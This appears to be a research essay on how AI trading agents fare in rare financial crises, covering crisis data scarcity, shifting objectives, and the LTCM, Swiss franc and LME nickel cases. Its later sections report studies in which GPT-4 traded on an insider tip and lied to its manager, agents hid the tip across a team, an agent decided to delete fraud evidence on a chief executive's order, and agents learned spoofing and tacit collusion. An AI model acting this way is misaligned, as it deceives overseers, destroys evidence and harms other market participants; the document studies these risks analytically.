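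The last column gives the upper limit on the crisis rate at 95% confidence, which is the rate at which a history of that length would have only a 5% chance of being clean. For 20 years, solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives about 14%, or one crisis every seven years. An owner would need about 127 clean years to rule out a rate above one crisis every 43 years.

This uncertainty can make it unclear whether a strategy is worth having. Suppose a strategy gains 5% in a normal year and loses 40% in a crisis year. It gains about 4% a year on average if a crisis comes once in 43 years, but loses about 1.3% a year if the annual chance of a crisis is 14%. Twenty years without a crisis are consistent with either rate.

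The calculation is limited because its database covers only banking crises, and a trading agent can also fail in a market crisis that happens without one. The database lists no American crisis beginning in 1998 or 2020, although markets were under severe strain in both years. If market crises came once a decade on average, a 20-year history would have only a 12% chance of missing them all, while a five-year history would have a 59% chance. The argument is therefore strongest for agents trained on short histories and for the most severe events. Crises may also cluster, which would make long periods without one more common than the table suggests.

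### Millions of prices, few crises

The financial system generates petabytes of data a day, but this does not make up for the shortage of crises. Recording one New York share every minute of the trading day yields about 98,000 prices a year, or nearly two million in 20 years. An agent can use these to measure ordinary volatility very precisely, but recording prices more often does not increase the number of crises in those 20 years. A crisis also produces thousands of prices, but they all come from one set of causes, one group of overstretched investors and one government response.

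In *Measuring Financial Risk in the Twenty-first Century* (1999), Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, argued that panics add a second peak at the far negative end of the distribution of price changes, so crashes are not simply larger versions of ordinary bad days. In his account, estimates of the extremes based on panic-free periods miss this peak. Such estimates also understate how closely different assets fall together in a panic, so they exaggerate the protection from holding a variety of them.

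Analysts sometimes discard the few crises in their data. In *A Framework for Understanding Market Crisis*, Richard Bookstaber describes this as normal procedure. An analyst with ten years of daily data, or about 2,500 observations, might throw out the 10 or 20 furthest out of line, such as the crash of 1987, and study the rest. Crises also drop out of some models' data as they age. MSCI's *Risk Modeling and the Crash of '87* (1992) warned that models using only the latest five years of data were about to lose October 1987, when an index of large American companies fell by 21.7%.

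### Why the next crisis may differ from the last

Even a history that includes several crises may be a poor guide to the next one. Danielsson and Uthemann trace every financial crisis to the same three weaknesses: high leverage, a rush for liquid assets when firms fear for their survival, and complexity that makes firms distrust one another. But the details are new each time. In 2008 the main channel was subprime mortgages, which banks had repackaged into securities, keeping the safest and riskiest slices. The authorities did not learn which data they had needed until the damage was done. This is partly because authorities try to prevent the crises they foresee, so those that still happen tend to be ones they did not foresee.

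Markets also change between crises. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, point out that new kinds of trader arrive, others leave, and financial innovation makes new moves possible. Traders and authorities learn from the last crisis and behave differently in the next, so old data becomes less useful. For example, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, in a single day in March 2023. Laeven and Valencia call the speed of the run unprecedented and attribute it partly to online banking.

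Two objectives can favour the same trades in every past crisis and different trades in the next. A reward that penalised the agent for holding anything except government bonds would have seemed sound in 1998, when frightened investors rushed into US Treasury bonds. The same reward would have kept the agent in a falling asset in Britain in autumn 2022, when pension funds were selling government bonds.

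### Risk from outside the market and from within it

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside the financial system, from endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system generates or amplifies because traders react to prices and their reactions move prices again. They compare exogenous risk to roulette, where no bet affects the wheel, and endogenous risk to poker, where the result depends on what the other players do.

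Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to wobble violently on its opening day in June 2000. People sway slightly from side to side as they walk, and in a crowd these sways normally cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which pushed it further and made them adjust again. Later tests found that the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply when ten more were added. An engineer could have watched 150 people cross at once every day for years without discovering the fault.

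Leverage can create a similar threshold in a market. A small fall in price has little effect while every fund can absorb it. Once some funds have to sell, the price falls further and forces others to sell. Danielsson and Shin conclude that a moderate fall is unlikely in a highly leveraged market, because the price tends either to hold or to fall a long way. That pattern would produce Greenspan's second peak. In October 1998, many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and when they all tried to close these trades, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days.

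The distinction between exogenous and endogenous risk is not sharp. A gust of wind started the bridge moving, and Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand later stressed that market volatility begins with outside shocks, even where feedback within the market produces much of it. For an objective, the origin of the shock matters less than whether past prices capture the market's reaction to it.

An ordinary back-test replays recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. Even if the recording includes a crash, it cannot show how much further prices would have fallen had this agent been selling too. Finding that out requires a simulated market in which other traders respond to the agent's trades.

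### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) ran into all of these difficulties in 1998. It began trading in February 1994 under celebrated bond traders and two economists, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared a Nobel prize in 1997. It bought assets that looked cheap, borrowed and sold similar assets that looked expensive, and waited for the prices to converge. After fees, investors earned 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996. In August 1997 the fund held $126 billion of assets with $6.7 billion of its own capital.

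In *Arbitrage*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains how LTCM measured its risk. Over five years of data, the correlations between its positions were typically 0.1 or less, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means moving in step. To be safe, the fund assumed 0.3. Its model predicted that the fund's value would have an annual volatility of 14.5%, but the actual figure was 11%, which suggested that the model was too cautious. When Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, the correlations rose to about 0.7, and LTCM lost 44% of its capital that month.

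A standard formula shows how much of this the correlations can explain. If a fund holds n equally risky positions, each with volatility σ and a correlation of ρ with the others, then

fund volatility = σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

With 20 positions, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the fund's volatility by about half. The model's volatility of 14.5% a year is about 4% a month, which the higher correlation raises to about 6%. A loss of 44% is still seven times that, so the individual positions must also have moved much further than the model predicted.

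Hall found that LTCM's risk figures left out the volatility of 1987. Including it would have raised the estimates and perhaps led the fund to borrow less. But the people who ran the fund remembered the 1987 crash. David Mullins, who joined LTCM from the Federal Reserve, had been associate director of the presidential inquiry into it. MacKenzie reports that LTCM also tested its portfolio against events too extreme for its statistical model, including a huge fall in share prices, a default by Italy and the failure of Europe's plan for a single currency.

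LTCM also knew that frightened investors might rush into safe assets and push its trades into loss. It expected other traders to step in and buy the assets that became too cheap, but many rivals had copied its positions and were selling too. LTCM had bet, for instance, that the share prices of Royal Dutch and Shell would converge, because both were claims on the income of the same oil group. Royal Dutch was overpriced relative to Shell by about 8% in 1997 and at times by more than 17% in the crisis, although the reasons for expecting convergence had not changed.

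MacKenzie relies heavily on interviews with LTCM's partners, who may prefer an account in which imitators did the damage. However, Costas Kaplanis, who ran arbitrage trading at the rival firm Salomon Brothers, also described widely shared trades and losses that spread as each holder sold. Danielsson and Shin describe the same feedback loop. If this account is right, LTCM could have learned from the 1987 data that markets sometimes move violently, but not how many other funds would hold its trades in 1998.

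### Shared causes, smaller shocks and other countries

Past crises still offer some general lessons. Greenspan thought that panic had changed little over the generations, from Dutch tulip bulbs to Russian shares. An owner who accepts this does not have to predict the next trigger, because a limit on leverage helps whether the trouble starts with a bank run, a default or a pandemic. The owner can write that limit from general knowledge, before the data show a need for it. It is harder to decide how strict the limit should be. Copying other firms would not have helped, because LTCM's assets were about 27 times its capital in early 1998, and the average for the five largest American investment banks at the end of that year was also 27.

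Smaller shocks are much more frequent than crises, and an agent can learn from them if the damage grows in proportion to the shock. If the damage becomes severe only above some threshold, surviving small shocks can make the agent seem safer than it is. LTCM started during the bond market turmoil of 1994 and made 28% before fees by December, while many other investors had large losses. The partners could reasonably have taken this as evidence that their methods worked under stress.

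Pooling data across countries adds fewer independent crises than it appears to. Thirty-eight countries over 20 years provide 760 country-years, which would almost guarantee some crises if they struck each country independently. But Laeven and Valencia find that banking crises rarely strike one country alone. Of the 46 in OECD members, 20 began in 2007 or 2008, and these are closer to one event than to 20 separate ones. Some of the rest occurred in very different settings, such as Estonia in 1992, soon after the break-up of the Soviet Union.

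None of the 46 crises began after 2008, so the years from 2009 to 2025 contain 646 country-years without a crisis. If these were independent, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above about one crisis per 216 country-years. Laeven and Valencia partly credit tougher regulation for the calm, and the true rate may well have fallen. But an owner who relied on that figure would be treating one long quiet period as hundreds of independent observations.

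### What language models remember

A large language model is trained on accounts of the 1929, 1987 and 2008 crises, so the shortage of crises does not limit it in the same way as an agent that learns only from prices. An agent trained on prices may look safe because its back-test contains no crisis. A language model is harder to test because it may look safe even in a back-test that includes a past crisis, if its training data included the outcome.

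*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes a study in which models recalled exact index levels and returns from before their training cutoff (the date their training text ends) but none from after it. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites similar evidence for the S&P 500 and says the problem lies in the model itself, where cleaning the input data cannot remove it. According to the survey, telling a model to ignore later events did not help, but using a model trained only on earlier text did.

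Language-model agents trade worse in periods they cannot recall from training. The survey cites *Profit Mirage*, in which the agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the later months could have been harder to trade. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) warns that comparing scores before and after the cutoff cannot by itself separate leaked knowledge from skill. As its title says, it concludes that the agents earn the return that comes from moving with the market (beta), not the extra return from skill (alpha). *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for trading around company earnings and bad news. Bad news about one company is a much milder stress than a market crisis.

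*MemTrial* (2026) tested agents that divided money among asset classes each month. None of the existing language-model methods beat an equal split, and the paper's new method came out almost level with it. The test began in July 2015 with 58 warm-up months, followed by 71 scored months ending in March 2026. The pandemic crash of March 2020 therefore fell in the warm-up and did not count towards any agent's score.

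*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* cites a more favourable finding, that a GPT model's ratings of headlines predicted later share price movements, especially for small companies. The headlines appeared after the model's cutoff, so recall cannot explain the result. The survey adds that the size of the bias depends on the task, and that in one test a model's general knowledge of a company hurt its performance more than knowledge of the future helped.

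All this is weak evidence about crises. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes attempts to block recall by hiding asset names and dates, but a model might still recognise the autumn of 2008 from price patterns. A cleaner test would be a crisis that begins after the model's training cutoff. If crises begin in one year out of 43, there is about a 2% chance that one will begin in a model's first year of use. Once a crisis has happened, developers will probably train the next model on accounts of it, so it will no longer serve as a test.

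Historical accounts of crises may improve a language model's interpretation of its objective more than its market forecasts. For example, a model given an account of how Long-Term Capital Management failed could infer that an owner who asks for steady growth does not want to borrow 26 times the fund's capital. Tests that score only returns in ordinary months do not measure whether language models make such inferences reliably.

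## Objectives that change or are unknown when a crisis comes

Even an owner with plenty of data on past crises could write the wrong objective for the next one, because a crisis often changes what people want. An owner who wanted profit now wants to avoid bankruptcy. Lenders want their money back, and a central bank or an exchange may drop a rule that everyone relied on. A trading agent keeps pursuing its old objective until somebody updates it or the agent itself detects the change.

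### The argument, premise by premise

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that changing objectives make AI especially unreliable in a financial crisis. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Software that acts on its own needs somebody to specify its objective beforehand.
2. If the objective can change, the software has to learn about the change from new instructions or from watching what people do.
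3. The rarer the relevant events, the fewer chances there are to learn, so both software and people make more mistakes.
4. In the most severe crises, nobody knows the concrete objective beforehand and past cases do not reveal it. The risk of catastrophic decisions is then greatest.

A fixed objective helps software learn. Daníelsson and colleagues describe a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go and surpassed every human player in under 48 hours by playing against itself. Winning means the same thing in every game of Go, so the program could generate as much practice as it needed. The objective is less fixed in everyday bank supervision because regulators amend their rules, but Danielsson and Uthemann think software can cope because it can read the new rulebook, watch how human supervisors apply it and soon find more cases to learn from.

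A severe crisis does not offer a series of similar cases to learn from. The authorities know they want to prevent important banks from collapsing, but that goal does not settle whose losses to cover or which laws to change. According to Danielsson's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, the practical aims emerge only as ministers, central bankers, judges and firms negotiate. Switzerland, for example, changed its law at short notice in 2023 to rescue Credit Suisse.

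This argument is conceptual and isn't based on an experiment. The point about rarity is the strongest, since neither people nor software can learn from cases that have not happened. The claim that the objective cannot be learned seems too strong. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that the authorities have long experience of resolving crises and understand the process fairly well, so past crises presumably show something about what governments will want.

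### From regulators to traders

Danielsson and Uthemann make this argument mainly about regulators and central banks that use AI. They rate how well AI suits each of these authorities' tasks. Routine risk management has ample data, stable rules and mostly clear objectives. In severe market turmoil, data are rare, any rule may change and the objectives are complex. A trading agent can go from routine conditions to severe turmoil in a morning, which is one reason to think the argument applies to traders too.

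The argument is weaker for traders in one respect. A trading firm does not have to balance the interests of taxpayers, depositors and foreign governments, and its managers can set a new objective without asking parliament. The managers also know a good deal about what they will want in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, describe a financial firm as maximising profit subject to not going bankrupt, an idea they take from a 1952 paper by A. D. Roy. Their earlier paper gives an illustrative figure, saying that firms maximise profit "perhaps 999 days out of a thousand" and try to survive on the other one, which would be about one trading day every four years.

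If that description is right, the owner's objective never changes. The condition about bankruptcy applies every day but affects decisions only when bankruptcy is near. An agent told only to maximise profit has an incomplete objective on all thousand days, though the omission makes no difference on 999 of them. The owner could have included the condition from the start.

Writing it in is harder than it sounds. Roy proposed minimising the chance that a return falls below some disastrous level, d. If an investor knows only the average return μ and the volatility σ, that chance is at most σ² / (μ − d)², provided μ is above d. The safest choice is then the one with the highest value of

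(μ − d) / σ

If d is the return on a safe asset, (μ − d)/σ is the Sharpe ratio. An agent that estimates μ and σ from calm years would again choose to sell crash insurance, even though its objective is meant to promote safety.

### What owners, lenders and authorities change

When a fund's goal changes from profit to survival, the right decision about the same trade can reverse. Suppose a fund has £10 million of capital, and its lenders will close it if this falls below £3 million. A trade has a 60% chance of gaining £4 million and a 40% chance of losing £4 million, so it gains £0.8 million on average. If the trade loses, the fund still has £6 million and stays in business. But if earlier losses have already reduced its capital to £6 million, losing another £4 million would leave it with £2 million, and the lenders would close it. An agent that maximises expected profit makes the trade in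 both cases, but an owner who wants to keep the business would probably refuse it in the second.

Lenders and risk managers change what the agent can do. The London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals, has a clearing house that stands between every buyer and seller and guarantees their trades. It takes a deposit, called margin, in case a firm defaults, and can demand more when prices move. According to the High Court judges Swift and Bright (2023), in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange*, firms must pay most demands made during the day within an hour. A firm with an open position can face a demand even if it has not traded that day. An agent trained with a fixed borrowing limit may have learned to buy as prices fall and wait for them to recover, a plan that fails if the lender demands the money back first.

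The hardest change to anticipate is when authorities change the rules, or change their own aims while leaving the rules alone. In their later paper, Danielsson and Uthemann point out that policymakers like to keep their intentions ambiguous, that senior officials change, and that officials do not know how they will react until they see the circumstances. Datasets therefore cannot include decisions that officials have not yet considered.

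### The price of a cash buffer

A simple example shows how much can depend on one number in the objective. Suppose it costs a firm 1 a day in lost profit to keep some spare cash, and the firm needs this cash on one day in 1,000. Without it, the firm loses L on that day. The average daily rewards are

with the buffer: −1

without the buffer: −L / 1,000

An agent that maximises average reward keeps the buffer only if L is more than 1,000. If cost and benefit both rise in proportion to the buffer's size, the agent keeps all of it when the owner sets L at 1,010 and none of it at 990.

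Nobody has observed L, and a firm that went through such a crisis without cash might no longer exist to report its loss. L also depends on what the owner wants. If the only cost is having to sell assets cheaply, the owner might put L at 600, and the agent would be right to drop the cash buffer. An owner who also counts the loss of the firm and all its future profits might put it at 5,000. Changing the objective from profit to survival therefore changes L in the formula, but the owner has to choose L while markets are calm and survival does not seem to be in question.

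The threshold also depends on how often crises come, which is itself uncertain. At one day in 2,000 it would be 2,000.

If a warning alarm sounded on 20 days in every 1,000, always including the crisis day, the agent could hold cash only on those days. The buffer would then cost 20 per crisis instead of 1,000, so any L above 20 would justify it. But this assumes the agent can still raise cash after the alarm, when other firms may be trying to do the same.

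### When the agent cannot see the change

An agent can respond to a change only if its data change too. Suppose the agent in the fund example sees market prices but not the fund's capital. Its data are the same whether the fund has £10 million or £6 million, so it makes the same decision in both cases. The fund's survival is at stake on so few days that it barely affects the average reward, so the agent acts as if only profit mattered unless the penalty for ruin is enormous. More training would not help, but adding the fund's capital and its lenders' limit to the agent's data would.

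Agents can also use market signals such as volatility to guess that something has changed. But volatility gives little warning when a policy is holding the price steady and the crisis begins when that policy ends.

### The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015

In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank set a minimum price of 1.20 francs for a euro and promised to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency to defend it. It repeated the promise on 18 December 2014, then abandoned the policy without warning on 15 January 2015. The franc rose by more than 40% against the euro within minutes.

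Breedon, Chen and colleagues studied trading on EBS, the main electronic market for the franc, in *Judgment Day* (2019). EBS records show whether a person or a computer was on each side of every trade. They also separate bank algorithms, which mostly carry out orders for customers or other parts of the bank, from the proprietary algorithms of hedge funds and similar firms, which trade for the firms' own profit. Together, the two kinds of algorithm accounted for about 70% of trading.

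| Euro–franc trading | People | Bank algorithms | Proprietary algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of liquidity supplied, 5–14 January | 38.8% | 54.1% | 7.1% |
| Share of liquidity supplied, 15 January | 68.4% | 25.1% | 6.5% |
| Share of price variance, 5–14 January | 17.4% | 45.0% | 37.6% |
| Share of price variance, 15 January | 1.0% | 90.7% | 8.3% |

In the table, a trader supplies liquidity when someone else accepts the trader's waiting order, and whoever accepts the order counts as the cause of each price movement. Bank algorithms supplied more than half of the liquidity before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, they supplied a quarter and caused nine-tenths of the price variance, while human traders made up the shortfall in liquidity. Human traders also traded closer to the middle of the market, with a typical spread of 0.92 hundredths of a per cent, compared with 1.22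 for bank algorithms and 1.91 for proprietary ones. All three spreads had been 0.21 before the announcement.

Much of this price movement carried little information. People contributed 69% of the movement in the estimated "efficient" price that day, while bank algorithms contributed 18% and proprietary algorithms about 1%. In their blog post *Algos all go?*, Breedon and colleagues say that algorithmic trading's contribution fell to near zero, but in the 2019 figures for the euro and franc this is true only of proprietary algorithms. Before the shock, both kinds of algorithm helped close gaps between the euro–franc price and the price of making the same exchange through dollars. In the week after, these gaps were more than ten times as frequent, and no group of traders reliably acted to close them.

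The central bank's return may have helped people more than software. At 9:53 a "wall" of orders to buy about €4 billion appeared, almost certainly from the central bank. Their prices kept changing, so that few led to a trade. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Judgment day*, the published version of the study, that people stabilised the market because they could interpret such signals most easily. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the 23 minutes before the wall appeared, people already supplied far more liquidity than they used, while bank algorithms accounted for 92% of the variance.

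The researchers could not see what instructions the algorithms had. About 30% of the trading by bank algorithms came from simple systems that collect and pass on customers' orders, so people made some of the trading decisions. Banks also had to hedge. A bank that has sold protection against a stronger franc usually buys francs as the franc rises, and the researchers estimated that the ten largest dealers might have needed to trade €4.5 billion for every 1% move. So an algorithm that bought francs at terrible prices may have been doing what its owner wanted.

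The clearest failure was therefore in the model, and people made the same mistake. Most studies of option prices find that traders had thought the floor was unlikely to be removed, though one estimates that they thought the chance was close to even. The public gap also mattered, because hedging that protected each bank helped to disrupt the market. The evidence for an owner gap is weak, and the study does not show whether liquidity suppliers made or lost money. An earlier version of the study, *Judgement Day* by Breedon, Chen and colleagues, found no evidence that algorithms had spread the damage to other currency pairs.

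### The cancelled nickel trades of 8 March 2022

In the nickel case, the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled trades that had already taken place. The price of nickel had been rising for days. The journalist Home (2023) reports that an independent review found five large traders at the centre of the crisis. Four had sold nickel they would later have to deliver or buy back, and the fifth, a financial firm, had bet on a rise. Early on 8 March the price passed $100,000 a tonne, more than double the previous day's close. The exchange stopped trading at 8:15 a.m. and at 12:05 p.m. cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

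The exchange said it had no choice but to cancel the trades. According to FIA's *Nickel futures bouncing back*, its executives feared that $19.7 billion of margin demands would push several member firms into default. But the cancellation took away other traders' profits. The hedge fund group Elliott said it lost $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street said it lost about $15 million. Both sued. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes a Jane Street statement saying traders should be confident that an exchange will respect "trades entered in good faith."

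They lost because the exchange's rulebook already allowed it to cancel any trade where it considered this appropriate, and traders had accepted the rulebook as a condition of using the market. City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal went further and held that the law required the exchange to have this power. The exchange's priority changed on 8 March, although its rules did not. *Central clearing and trade cancellation* (2024), a paper from the US Office of Financial Research, notes that a clearing house exists largely to make sure that trades are honoured, and that cancelling them conflicts with this.

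This matters for any agent that counts a profit as soon as it makes a trade. Suppose it sells nickel on the exchange at a gain of $10 million and protects itself with a trade elsewhere that loses $8 million. It expects to make $2 million. If the exchange cancels the nickel sale, only the $8 million loss remains. With a probability of cancellation c, the expected profit in millions of dollars is

2 × (1 − c) − 8 × c = 2 − 10c

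The pair of trades loses money on average if c is above 20%. An exchange is also more likely to cancel sales at extreme prices, which are the ones that look most profitable. If the written objective rewards agreed trades, it uses a poor proxy for money received. If it rewards money received but the agent assumes that c is zero, the fault is in the agent's model, not the objective.

The sources do not show that trading agents caused the nickel crisis or made this mistake in it. The best-documented failure was in how the exchange's staff handled its own controls. Automatic "price bands" rejected orders too far from recent prices. The FCA, the British financial regulator, found that the exchange had only fairly junior staff on duty overnight, whose training covered only mistaken orders and rogue algorithms as causes of a disorderly market. As the price soared, they accommodated the rise, even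 disabling the bands, and did not alert senior managers. The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million.

### How well people cope, and whether software can be told

The nickel case supports the objection to Danielsson and Uthemann that people also do badly when objectives change. They accept this, but argue that people have a way of coping that AI lacks. In a severe crisis, they argue, officials, politicians and firms with different knowledge meet and work out what they want. That may be true of governments, but on the night of 8 March a few junior employees made the decisions without such a meeting. The Swiss case is better evidence for human judgment, although it is a single event.

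Software also has the advantage that an owner can send a new instruction to every agent at once, in plain English if the agents are language models. This works well when the owner knows what has changed, as with a new borrowing limit, but less well when the news is public and its meaning is unclear. After the Swiss announcement, the euro stayed at its old price for 44 seconds, a very long time for a trading algorithm, even though the central bank's huge buy orders had disappeared 15 seconds before the announcement.

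An agent may also disregard an instruction. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal share tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip and lied to its supervisors. Today's models are very different, so the experiment shows only that telling an agent about a rule does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

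As a last resort, the owner can switch the agent off. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that this could cause more disruption where other systems depend on the AI. Even with a single trading agent, switching it off only stops new trades, and somebody still has to manage its existing positions during the crisis.

### Learning quickly without chasing noise

Some learning methods are designed for changing conditions. One gives recent data more weight than old data. Another runs several models side by side and relies more on whichever has been forecasting best. In *Answering the Queen* (2021), Fouliard and colleagues used the second approach to forecast financial crises. Danielsson and Uthemann cite this and similar work as evidence that AI can forecast crises more precisely than older methods, but they doubt that the advantage extends to crises unlike any before. This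 work also tests only forecasting, and an agent that forecasts a crisis correctly could still lack information about whether its owner would rather sell at a loss or wait.

Faster learning has a cost, which a simple method makes clear. Each day the agent updates its estimate of the average return:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × today's return

The weight *a* sets how fast the agent learns. If daily volatility is 1% and the true average return is 0.1%, the best position under the reward function from the first section is £5 million.

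| Weight on today's return | Share of a lasting change learned in 5 days | Typical error in estimated return | Typical error in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.07% | £3.5 million |
| 10% | 41% | 0.23% | £11 million |
| 50% | 97% | 0.58% | £29 million |

The fastest learner adapts to a real change within a week. But in ordinary markets, the error in its position is typically almost six times the size of the correct position, because it responds to random price movements as if they were real changes. The slowest learner avoids most of this error, but it would still be trading on old assumptions when a short crisis ended.

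It can be hard to tell over-adjustment from a sensible lesson. FIA reports that many firms pulled back from the exchange after the nickel cancellation, and that trading fell in other metals as well. Their caution was reasonable if the High Court's decision made future cancellations more likely, as the paper from the Office of Financial Research argues. Otherwise, it may have been an overreaction to one extraordinary morning.

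An agent that learns from recent data also forgets older data. In the cash buffer example with a crisis loss of 5,000, the agent should always keep the buffer. Suppose it learns the daily cost of having no buffer by the same method, with a weight of 1% and a starting estimate of zero. On the day of a crisis, its estimate jumps to 50, ten times the true average of 5, and it starts to hold cash. Each calm day then reduces the estimate by 1%. After 390 days the estimate falls below 1, and the agent drops the buffer. If the chance of a crisis is one in 1,000 each day, there is a 68% chance that the next crisis comes after the agent has dropped the buffer.

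## Agents that profit by harming the market

The owners described so far were losing money, so they had a reason to correct a bad objective. An owner whose agent profits at other people's expense has much less reason to look for a fault. Such an agent may break a rule, mislead other traders or stop competing with its rivals. This creates a public gap, and also an owner gap if the owner wanted to stay within the law as well as make a profit. Even then, the accounts may look healthy until a regulator investigates.

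### Breaking rules for profit

Insider trading means buying or selling on important information that is not yet public, usually in breach of a duty to keep it secret. The GPT-4 experiment mentioned in the previous section, by Scheurer and colleagues (2023), tested whether a language model would do this under pressure to perform. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes how GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated stock market and, after receiving an insider tip and trading, had to report to a fictional manager. The prompt did not directly tell it to lie.

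The researchers also varied the general instructions, from ones that permitted the trade or stressed profit to ones that strongly discouraged it. These changes to the written objective substantially affected how likely GPT-4 was to use the tip, even though the opportunity and the pressure stayed the same. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports that the concealment continued even when a separate party asked for disclosure.

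*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* argues that these results do not establish an intention to deceive. The experimenters supplied the role and the goal, so GPT-4 may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader. GPT-4 also produced each step from text that included its earlier steps, so a lie to the manager was not independent of the earlier concealment. This is a fair point about intent, but it gives a trading firm little reassurance, because a firm also gives its agent a role and a goal, and the agent's earlier actions stay in its records.

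GPT-4's behaviour varied between runs because the experiment used a setting that adds randomness to its choice of words. It makes sense to treat rule-breaking by such an agent as a rate. If an agent misuses a tip 1% of the time and receives 50 tips a year, it has a 39% chance of committing at least one breach that year.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) reuses the same insider-trading scenario, giving the decision either to one agent or to a team of three and changing only the pressure applied before the final choice. The team version tests whether the agents coordinate to make the trade and hide the reason for it. Dividing the work could also hide an insider tip without any agent lying, because an agent that receives only a recommendation to buy can truthfully report that it followed one.

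In one version, the prompt warns that regulators are examining trades closely and will probably notice. This helps to separate two kinds of agent. Suppose the reward subtracts fines from profit. The expected reward from using a tip is then

G − q × F

where G is the gain, q is the chance that the regulator finds out and F is the fine. With a gain of £2 million and a fine of £10 million, an agent that maximises this reward uses the tip whenever q is below 20%. An agent that obeys the rule for its own sake would refuse at any value of q. Hall wants firms to test for exactly this difference. The wording of the prompt makes it harder to see, because one message warns of somebody being "unhappy with us acting on insider information if this gets discovered". A model could reasonably infer that the firm minds the discovery more than the trade.

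*I must delete the evidence* (2026) shows how a commercial objective can go wrong outside trading. An agent at a fictional company had instructions to put profitability first, minimise legal liabilities and follow the chief executive's directives. The chief executive then ordered it to delete the messages of an employee who had found evidence of fraud. Other messages indicated that the chief executive had physically harmed the employee. In some responses, the agent described all this and concluded that it had to delete the records. Destroying evidence arguably satisfies the letter of "minimise legal liabilities". These examples come from the most explicit category of responses, so they do not indicate how common the behaviour is. Obedience to the direct order may also explain the agent's behaviour just as well as the profit objective does.

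### Manipulating prices

A market manipulator moves a security's price, unlike an insider, who uses information about where the price will go. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models in finance, defines market manipulation as artificially affecting the supply of or demand for a security. Its examples include spreading false information and making an asset look more actively traded than it is.

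The reward function in the first section shows why an agent might learn to manipulate the market. Its main term is the position multiplied by the next change in price. An agent gets the same reward whether it forecasts a price change or causes it, so the function rewards manipulation even if the programmer only meant to reward forecasting.

An agent that trains only on recorded prices cannot discover that manipulation is profitable. It could discover this through live trading or in a simulated market where other traders react. Wei Jiang describes simulations of this second kind, in which agents discovered that placing and quickly cancelling orders moved prices in their favour. A better simulator can therefore help an agent estimate its own effect on prices more accurately and also teach it to exploit that effect.

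Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and his team reproduced spoofing in laboratory models of a market to learn when it works and how to detect it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI*. The researchers introduced the tactic themselves rather than having an agent discover it. Wellman worries that AI systems will learn to manipulate markets by themselves. He also said that nobody outside the industry knew how much manipulation firms had already automated, because trading firms keep their methods secret. There is thus evidence that agents could learn to spoof, but very little about how often they do.

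### Colluding without an agreement

Tacit collusion happens when rivals, without agreeing to, compete less hard than they could and all earn more as a result. The first learning programs that economists found doing this set prices in shops and other product markets. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that such programs could learn, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level by punishing any rival that undercut them.

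In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked whether traders with private information could learn something similar. Their simulated market runs in rounds, each with a new asset whose true value becomes public at the end. Two speculators know this value in advance and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders, and a third group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price falls below the asset's usual value. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed which, and sets the price using what it has learned from 10,000 past rounds.

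As a simplified example of the speculators' dilemma, suppose good news makes the asset worth £12 more than usual, and each million units the speculators buy raises the price by £1.

| Profit of one speculator | Rival buys 3 million | Rival buys 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 3 million | £18 million | £15 million |
| Buys 4 million | £20 million | £16 million |

Buying 4 million earns a speculator more than holding back, whatever the rival does. Two speculators who think only about the current round will therefore each buy 4 million and earn £16 million, although each would earn £18 million if both held back. In the study's formulas, buying 4 million corresponds to full competition and holding back corresponds to a perfect cartel. The public is better off with competition, because the price then reflects £8 of the £12 of good news, compared with only £6 under the cartel.

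Repeated trading makes it possible for speculators to trade less aggressively. A speculator who cheats on the cartel gains an extra £2 million once. If both speculators then trade aggressively for two rounds, each earns £2 million less per round than under the cartel. The study values profit in each round at 95% of profit in the round before, so those two losses are worth about £3.7 million, which is more than the gain from cheating.

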